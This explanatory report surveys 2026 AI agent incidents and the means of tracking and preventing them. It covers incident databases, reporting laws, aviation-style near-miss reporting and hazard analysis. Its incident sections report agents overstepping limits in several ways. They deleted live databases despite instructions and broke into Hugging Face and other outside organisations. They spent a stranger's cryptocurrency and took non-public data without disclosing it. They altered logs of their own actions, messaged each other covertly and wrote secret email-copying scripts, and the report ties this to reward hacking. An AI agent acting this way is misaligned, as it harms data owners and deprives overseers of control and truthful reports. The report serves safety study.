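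The faster an agent acts, the more it can do before anyone intervenes. If an agent takes r actions a minute and a person needs T minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent takes about r × T more actions before it stops. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute would take about 120 more during a ten-minute delay.

Many of those actions may be harmless or easy to undo, such as deleting a paragraph, but a deleted disk may be impossible to recover. The important figure for catastrophic failures is therefore the probability of an irreversible command, which may be a tiny part of the agent's overall error rate.

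Long tasks give the agent more chances to issue such a command. If one action in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, an agent that takes 300 actions per task would make one in about 0.3% of tasks. A firm that ran 1,000 tasks a day would have about three such mistakes a day. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If the agent wrongly assumes at step 20 that it is working on a test copy, every later step may look sensible and still damage the live system.

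### Agents in customers' hands

In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

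Something similar happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a test copy of its systems. The agent hit a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. That volume held the live database. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took about nine seconds.

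The agent had used an access key that PocketOS's staff created for managing web addresses. The staff did not know that the key could also delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so one command destroyed both. Common-cause failures like this make backup equipment less useful than it looks.

Rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to Yeni Akit's *Yapay zekâ şirketi çökertti*. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick for a person, but the deletion had taken only about nine seconds.

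News reports disagree on whether PocketOS recovered its data. The Slovak site info.sk reported that the last twelve weeks of data were permanently lost. When Crane described the deletion on X on 25 April, the newest usable backup he knew of was three months old, which is consistent with that report. Railway's documentation was also consistent with it. After another customer deleted a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the company's programming interface were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website.

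But Railway had another copy. Crane confirmed on Monday 27 April that he had his data back, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway said the same, so the reports of permanent loss were premature. The copy came from disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site, even for customers who have set up no backups themselves, according to *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later plea for help in which the Railway customer docrocket-mad cites Railway's blog. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface as well.

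When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which some newspapers called a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent issued the command, because a language model can write a plausible explanation from the session record, as anyone else could. The episode is better evidence that written rules don't reliably restrain an agent. Rules make a forbidden action less likely, but an agent can still delete data unless its key lacks permission to do so.

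Other agents have overstepped without breaking anything. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to open applications on employees' accounts at NewCore. One employee had told the bot four times not to act on its own. The agents did not reach NewCore's data. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. At Meta, an employee complained that the company's Muse agent had sent a reminder about a private message in the encrypted app Signal, although the employee had not given it access to other apps. Meta called such cases isolated.

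### The Hugging Face intrusion

Agents that a developer is testing aren't deployed in the strict sense, because nobody relies on them for real work. But they can still affect other people's systems, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

That August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion. The company had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards.

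The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. They went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI took much longer to respond:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Began leaving each other messages during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
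| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal server that supplies software packages | Traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the same server until it failed | Took the server offline, tightened access and resumed the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again | No response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data, after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion |
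| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the intrusion.

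OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight, but stopping that one test might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI took much stronger measures on 5 and 6 July, but agents had internet access again two days later.

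OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. It limited their 91-page study to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes mostly from the company itself. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has complained that the outside researchers had limited access to OpenAI's systems.

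Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* reports that the study's 1,206 agents were supposed to work independently but exchanged over 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion, and agents later tried to alter the records of their actions. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, so testing any single agent would have missed much of the danger.

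By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down, but it found one more version running on 29 July. California sued the company in mid-November under the state's unfair-competition law, and its complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it neglected safety and says every large developer faces the same risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models from inside the company.

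### Other agents under test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but somebody had connected them to the internet by mistake. Hindustan Times describes what happened in each case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
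- An internal research model took over unrelated accounts before backing off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the first three cases came from tests going back to April and that the malicious package ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system. Opus 4.7's error differs from those of OpenAI's agents because Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a company in a simulation, and the faulty connection made the attack real.

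The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 122 test runs in August. It recorded 19 actions in which models tried social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. One run can contain several such actions, and the models may have had different numbers of runs, so these counts don't show how much more prone one model is to manipulation than the other.

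OpenAI has also found older cases by reviewing its records. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four from June 2026, three of which the company discovered only in August or September. In one, an agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission, then dismissed the question because the details were public and the money might be abandoned. In another, an agent looking for public information downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't mention this in its answer.

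In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company has now notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes of data will take months.

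Crane knew within ten minutes that PocketOS's database was gone. An agent that only copies data is harder to notice because it usually causes no outage for the victim to investigate.

**The Australian Medicare case** probably happened during testing, though the evidence is indirect. In June an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation. California's complaint lists Australian government websites among the targets of agents that got out of OpenAI's test environments. In one of the June cases that OpenAI disclosed, an agent under test took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website. That could be the same event, but Financiarul does not name the country. None of these accounts suggests that a customer was using the agent.

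OpenAI disclosed **the email case** on 18 November 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* that on 17 October an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness as part of its training. When the session grew too long, the software replaced its history with a summary, a routine step in long tasks. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for an unrelated script about vehicle costs, and then wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address. In its written reasoning, the agent called the recipient "attacker".

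The agent retrieved the original request, which had nothing to do with email, but attributed the mismatch to a quirk of the test and never ran the programs. OpenAI's automated monitoring found this case and eight similar ones in the same training run. The company suspects that the behavior came partly from training data meant to teach models to resist prompt injection, the practice of hiding hostile instructions in text that an agent reads. It has removed one such dataset, but says the data can't be the only cause because models trained without it have behaved similarly.

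### From testing to deployment

These tests don't measure how often agents fail when customers use them, because OpenAI ran the July tests without the filters and automatic reviews that its commercial agents have, and set the agents tasks that required hacking. OpenAI also says that its commercial safeguards would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. That may well be true, but the company is judging its own product after the event.

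Some of the behaviour arose in more ordinary work. The October agent was writing about fitness, and the agent that made the first attempt to get around OpenAI's internet restrictions, on 8 May, was completing a spreadsheet. OpenAI had accidentally made the spreadsheet task impossible, because it relied on online files that the agent could not open. Customers often make the same mistake by sending a broken link or forgetting to share a folder.

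The models were under test, but much of the software around them was in real use and so met the definition of a deployed system. The server that the agents took over supplied software for many of OpenAI's research projects, and Hugging Face's customers were using its servers when the agents broke in. Isolated test environments are supposed to keep tests separate from systems in real use, but they failed to do so in these cases.

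### The dispute over "loss of control"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. His main example is OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Russell warns that the same could easily happen in financial markets. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

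Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control". The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, she wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that such terms lead to groupthink. In her view, people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task that the AI was "directed and given access to do". She also wrote that very few people understand the limits of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run software they don't trust.

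Much of the evidence that emerged later supports Khlaaf. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, then gave it hacking tasks in an environment with serious weaknesses. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, which makes the incident ordinary reward hacking, though with unusually large consequences. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that scoring programs in earlier training may have failed to detect cheating and so rewarded it, which would make later cheating more likely.

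Two parts of Khlaaf's explanation are less convincing. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, but it had not given them access to Hugging Face, and it had tried to keep them off the internet. A faulty objective also explains some cases less well than others. One of OpenAI's June agents kept working on a way around its internet ban after it had found another route to an answer, and even after the task was over. The October agent abandoned its assigned document and did something that was very unlikely to earn it a reward. Bad training might still explain both cases, but only if "faulty objective" includes habits that an agent carries from one task to another.

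Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, gives nearly the same account of the cause as Khlaaf, saying the model hacked because that was the easiest way to do well on an exam. But he concludes that "the AI itself was the attacker" and that governments need to see what companies are building before release. He and Khlaaf disagree more about what to call the incident than about what happened. OpenAI takes a position between the two, describing the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

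The wording could affect who gets the blame. "Rogue" suggests an agent with a will of its own and makes its developer look like a victim. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, compares the developer to a dog owner who can't escape responsibility for a bite by saying that the dog went rogue. The term "loss of control" doesn't excuse the developer either. California uses it in its case against OpenAI as evidence that the company was careless.

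By the UN panel's definition, OpenAI had lost control of some agents by 8 July, because its restrictions had failed and it could not stop an intrusion it didn't know about. OpenAI did stop the agents once it understood what was happening, so "lost control" would be misleading if it suggested that nobody could have. Russell's phrase describes OpenAI's position, which makes it compatible with Khlaaf's explanation of what caused the agents' behaviour.

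A more practical disagreement is whether better scoring and stronger isolation would be enough. If so, incidents should become rare as developers fix their test environments. If agents have learned a general habit of working around restrictions, isolation will contain the habit in tests, but customers will still encounter it. The October case gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, though it is limited evidence because it involved one training run of one unreleased model. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, avoids the vocabulary problem by scoring each case on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and what it did to hide this.

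### Severity and near misses

| Event | In use or under test | Known harm | Worse harm that did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | In use | Temporary loss of a live database | Permanent loss |
| PocketOS | In use | Over 30 hours of disruption | Permanent loss of three months of bookings |
| Grok Bot at NewCore | In use | None | Access to employees' email and calendars |
| Hugging Face | Under test | Intrusion, copying of private code and data | Changes to software that others download |
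| Anthropic's security tests | Under test | Four outside intrusions, some deleted records | Wider spread of the malicious package |
| Medicare | Probably under test | Access to non-public data | Unclear until investigators report |
| October email scripts | Under test | None | Secret copying of a user's email |

None of these events is known to have caused a death or injury, or to have cost anywhere near California's threshold of $1 billion, so they fall far short of catastrophe under the laws on advanced AI. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the lower category in California's law, the critical safety incident. That category includes some kinds of deception, and the agents' attempts to alter their records might qualify because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception.

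If EU law had applied, the cases that exposed personal information could have counted as serious incidents, because the EU's definition includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The PocketOS case fits the definition less clearly, because its customers lost a weekend's business and a court would have to decide whether that was serious harm to property.

The October scripts and the Grok Bot attempts were near misses. PocketOS and Replit were incidents because people lost access to data they needed. They were also near misses for permanent data loss, which PocketOS avoided because its supplier had a copy that Crane did not know about.

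The Hugging Face intrusion included at least two near misses. On OpenAI's network, an agent replaced a trusted piece of software with a version it controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. At Hugging Face, agents altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change into the main code, but the proposal was closed before any altered code reached a release. Hugging Face distributes models and data to developers around the world, so an unnoticed malicious change could have led to a common-cause failure at many companies.

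## Incident databases and reporting duties

Companies can guard against a failure that happened elsewhere only if they hear about it, usually from a public database, a news story or a regulator. These sources all leave a lot out, so they are poor evidence of how often AI systems fail or whether those systems are getting safer.

### How an event becomes a record

An incident can be reported only after somebody notices it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached the police. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, after an internal review. Outsiders notice some incidents. In September the research group Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts in May and June to hack the country's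 national archives. The attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news stories, and its editors review them and search for more. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. A large group came from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some faked election videos there and then searched older local news coverage. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and don't measure how often harm occurred. Some incidents are also added years late. One of the 148 dates from February 2023, when Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey.

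The record also depends on which companies publish their failures. METR's catalogue of agent incidents had 44 cases, and 24 of them came from public documents, 21 published by Anthropic and three by OpenAI. Anthropic's larger share is probably due more to how much it discloses than to how its agents behave. None of the 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitoring or erased its logs, but an agent that did so would be much less likely to end up in a catalogue. METR acknowledges it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

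Finally, somebody has to decide what caused the event and how severe it was. Increasingly, a language model does this.

### Four collections compared

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms. The OECD's monitor gathers news coverage and sorts it into incidents and hazards. The MIT AI Incident Tracker recodes the AI Incident Database's reports and adds no incidents of its own. The fourth collection comes from an order that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, first issued in 2021. The order requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

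| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | NHTSA crash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports, mostly news | Public sources, mostly news | AI Incident Database | Companies, by law |
| What counts | Harm or near harm involving AI | Harm, or an event that could plausibly cause it | Same as its source | Certain crashes with the system in use within 30 seconds of impact |
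| Who codes it | Editors | A language model | A language model, on a five-point severity scale | The company, which states the worst injury |
| Total | Incident numbers up to 1,697 on 21 September 2026 | Over 14,000 entries by mid-2026 | None of its own | 522 crashes in the first release, June 2022 |

The totals are not comparable. The OECD figure comes second-hand from Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, which also puts the AI Incident Database at over 5,000 entries. That is about three times the number of incidents in the database, perhaps because Globaia counted news reports, and the database often holds several reports for one incident. Combining collections makes the problem worse. A new European register started with 25,824 records from seven collections, but Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* notes that several records may describe the same event.

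Much of this material concerns misuse. In Atherton's grouping of the 148 new incidents, 64 involve scams, political manipulation or sexual images, and 18 involve robots, cars and other physical systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems for generating video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents, and that the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A surge in deepfake scams lowers the share of everything else, so this decline doesn't mean that AI systems failed less often.

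NHTSA's order doesn't depend on journalists, but it still relies on companies to report honestly and completely. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports on the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### How reliable the severity ratings are

Severity is the most important thing to code correctly for catastrophic failures, and it seems to be one of the hardest. The MIT tracker rates ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of these ratings in which two experts independently read ten incidents. Agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

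Several language models then agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other, which is a low standard. The researchers also rewrote the instructions for one of the other classifications until the best model reached the human level. They used the same ten incidents to do this, so they plan to check the result on new ones. Until then, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from a small change in the number of incidents rated 4 or 5.

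Automatic coding can also make it unclear what counts as one incident. In August 2026 newspapers reported that a British project had recorded more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in a month. The monitor logged this coverage as a single incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). The AI-written justification cites injury to people through cyberattacks, but the entry lists only psychological harm and harm to the public interest. The monitor had also logged an earlier study by the same project as a single incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026).

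### The Loss of Control Observatory

Those figures come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded over 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Eastern Eye reports that it had by then recorded more than 1,600 in the year.

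Its definition of loss of control is broad and, according to Dalmacija Danas, covers cases with clear signs of deceptive or manipulative behaviour. In one case, a personal agent called OpenClaw tried to get its user into a gym class in Australia by removing another member from the waiting list. It later apologised but could not put the person back. The agent acted wrongly, but people could still stop it, so this was not loss of control as the United Nations panel uses the term. Most of the recorded cases caused no serious harm.

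The cases come from posts on X, mostly by software developers. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain how the project selected them in its first study, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026:

1. A program collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
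3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from its text and screenshots. It gave 895 posts at least 5 out of 9, meaning clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour with no equally plausible mundane explanation.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents.

Claude's scores agreed well with those of two human reviewers on a test of 52 posts, but that is too few to establish the low error rate this method needs. If Claude wrongly passed only one post in 500, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms. Screenshots are also easy to fake, although the researchers told Claude to give lower scores to doubtful ones, and they read many of the highest-scoring cases themselves.

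The count also misses cases that nobody noticed or posted. Posts on X overrepresent developers, who can read an agent's logs, compared with people such as hospital clerks, who see only the result. The Observatory therefore thinks its figures are probably too low.

The July figure may not be a record, despite the OECD entry's title, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already counted 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If the project's method has stayed the same, the count must have fallen sharply by June before it rose again.

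### The missing denominator

A count of incidents is the product of three quantities: how much people use the systems, how often each use causes harm, and what share of the harm somebody reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that raw counts mix all three. Suppose a database records 10 agent incidents one year and 50 the next. Here are two explanations:

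| | Year 1 | Year 2, if use and reporting grew | Year 2, if agents got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Harmful errors per million tasks | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Share of errors reported | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Actual harmful errors | 100 | 250 | 500 |

The count rises fivefold either way, but in the middle column the agents have become twice as reliable. Harm still grows in that column, from 100 errors to 250, so a falling rate doesn't mean less total harm. Mengesha and colleagues would call the middle column "mitigating" and the last one "escalating". They recommend leaving the trend unclassified when nobody can estimate use or harm well enough to choose a label.

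The same arithmetic applies to the Observatory, where incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months of data while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point to this gap, which is reasonable evidence that the rise in incidents was not just a rise in online discussion. But the remaining increase, a factor of 4.9/1.7 or about 2.9, could reflect more use, a higher failure rate, or both. If people's use of agents grew 2.9-fold in those months, the failure rate need not have changed. That much growth is plausible, since OpenClaw became popular early in 2026, but only the companies know how much use grew.

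Even the recorded number of harmful events can depend on how reporters write them up. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and twelve for 2025, with a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of that increase must come from a few entries that summarise many conversations, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

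In NHTSA's first release of crash data, 273 of the 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems involved Teslas. Tesla had far more cars with these systems on the road than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data back automatically, so the company learned of crashes that other manufacturers would have missed. NHTSA warned readers not to use these numbers to compare manufacturers.

### ARTEX and the outages of November 2026

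Incident counts also become inaccurate when people attribute an event to AI without evidence. On 13 November 2026, the FBI published an advisory about ARTEX, an openly available program that uses a language model to automate break-ins. An FBI office's post about ARTEX received more than 5 million views. Microsoft 365 had a widespread outage the day before the advisory, the FAA stopped takeoffs nationwide for hours on the day it was published, and major banks had problems the following Monday.

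*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), a Newsweek article, found no evidence of a link between ARTEX and the outages. Faulty networking equipment caused the FAA's problem, and Microsoft blamed a technical issue. The causes of some other outages were still unclear on 17 November, so a link to one of them might yet emerge. But the timing is very weak evidence for a link, because attackers had been using ARTEX since August and 13 November was only the day the FBI chose to publish.

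Evidence of a link would have to come from the affected systems, for instance logs or recovered attack code. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of 289 reported attacks, grades each entry by such evidence, with 146 rated confirmed, 110 strong and 33 only suspected. The details Stanton reports would not be enough to list the outages even as suspected.

ARTEX is also a case of misuse. Its developer intended it for authorised security tests, and it breaks into systems as designed, but criminals choose the targets. If investigators traced an outage to ARTEX, the outage would show how dangerous the tool is when criminals use it, but it would not be evidence of how often AI systems malfunction.

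### Who must report what

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require companies to report some incidents to the authorities:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
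| AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

A triage model for emergency patients is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, so its supplier would have to report a death that the model caused. But the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, so this duty will not begin until December 2027. The supplier would not have to report the death under California's SB 53 unless it also developed frontier models. New York's RAISE Act is similarly limited to a few large developers, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident.

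The public has learned almost nothing from these reports so far. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but the data in it will be anonymized and aggregated. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Most public knowledge of the 2026 agent incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them and outsiders who found them.

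California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI found three of its four June cases in August or September, so even a strict deadline would not have revealed them sooner. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes. They favour continuous monitoring of public posts for that purpose, though it would miss any case that the people involved do not make public.

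AGORA's text of SB 53 provides two ways to report safety problems that a developer doesn't disclose. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which may review their reports but doesn't have to. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, and the attorney general must publish an annual summary of those employees' reports.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

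None of these duties covers near misses in general. Aviation has collected reports of near misses since the 1970s, partly because of a crash that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

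NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

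AI has only part of what makes this work:

NASA is a neutral recipient of pilots' reports. It has no power to punish pilots, and they trust it to keep their names secret. METR played a similar role on a small scale when companies gave it two of its 44 incidents anonymously. California's reports are confidential too, but they go to the state, whose attorney general can seek penalties under the same law.

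SB 53 protects employee whistleblowers, but it gives developers no immunity for mistakes they report themselves. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has good reason to define "critical safety incident" as narrowly as it can. However, immunity is harder to justify for a company that ignored warnings for weeks than for a tired pilot who misheard an instruction.

Pilots can recognise a near miss because they have common training and know what a normal flight looks like. Many users of AI don't know what the system should have done, and a nurse who corrects one bad triage ranking may not see it as a near miss. AI agents do have an advantage over aviation, because software can record everything an agent does. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of its cases.

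Airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a report from one airline's crew is useful to other airlines. Reports of AI incidents are similarly useful to companies that build on the same model or use the same supplier. PocketOS's accident, for example, was a useful warning to every Railway customer whose access keys could delete live data.

Protection for the company seems the hardest of these to arrange, because lawmakers would have to give up some power to punish just when the public is angry about AI incidents. They could limit the protection to near misses and keep the penalties for harm and for concealment, roughly as aviation does.

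An AI reporting system like NASA's would find hazards but wouldn't measure how common they are. NASA warns against using its reports to calculate rates, because people choose whether to send them. Aviation accident rates combine mandatory accident reports with flight hours. Road-safety researchers can calculate similar rates for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. For AI agents, the equivalent of flight hours or mileage would be the number of tasks completed, broken down by the kind of access the agent had. Developers could calculate this from their records, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires them to publish it.

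## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Engineers use hazard analysis to identify how a system could cause harm before anything goes wrong, whereas incident reports help them only afterwards. A safety case is an argument, based on the results of the hazard analysis, that the system is safe enough to use.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its databases. The agent does 1,000 tasks a day, mostly on test copies, but its access key also opens the live database of customer records. A language model chooses the commands and a tool runs them. An engineer must confirm any deletion on an approval screen, and a backup system copies the live database every night. The catastrophe to prevent is permanent loss of the customer records. Analysts using three well-known methods would find quite different dangers in this system.

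### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail and trace each failure's effects on the whole system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes this as a bottom-up approach. Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time, and multiply the scores.

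| Component | Failure | Effect | S | O | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistakes the live database for a test copy | Tries to delete live records | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Command tool | Times out and runs a command twice | Duplicate records, a few hours of repairs | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Approval screen | Omits the name of the database | Engineer may approve a deletion she would have refused | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
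| Backup system | Stops copying without an alert | None until the company needs the copy | 3 | 3 | 9 | 81 |

Checking every part makes engineers less likely to overlook a mundane fault such as the silent backup failure. But the product of the scores ranks a few hours of repairs above the deletion of the customer records. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the product with a priority table that gives severity the most weight. The backup failure also gets a low severity score because the engineers considered it alone, although it would be catastrophic if combined with a deletion.

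### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree starts with the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The company's tree, with invented probabilities, looks like this:

- Permanent loss of the records (AND)
  - The agent sends a delete command to the live database: 1 in 10,000 tasks
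  - The engineer approves it: 1 in 10
  - The company has no usable backup (OR)
    - The backup system has stopped copying: 2%
    - The copy is damaged: 3%

If the events are independent, the probabilities at an AND gate multiply. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the chances that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from 1:

P(no usable backup) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) ≈ 0.05

P(loss) = 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

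That is one loss in two million tasks, or about one every five and a half years. The tree can also guide spending, since halving the engineer's error rate halves the risk, while halving the share of damaged copies reduces it by only about 30%.

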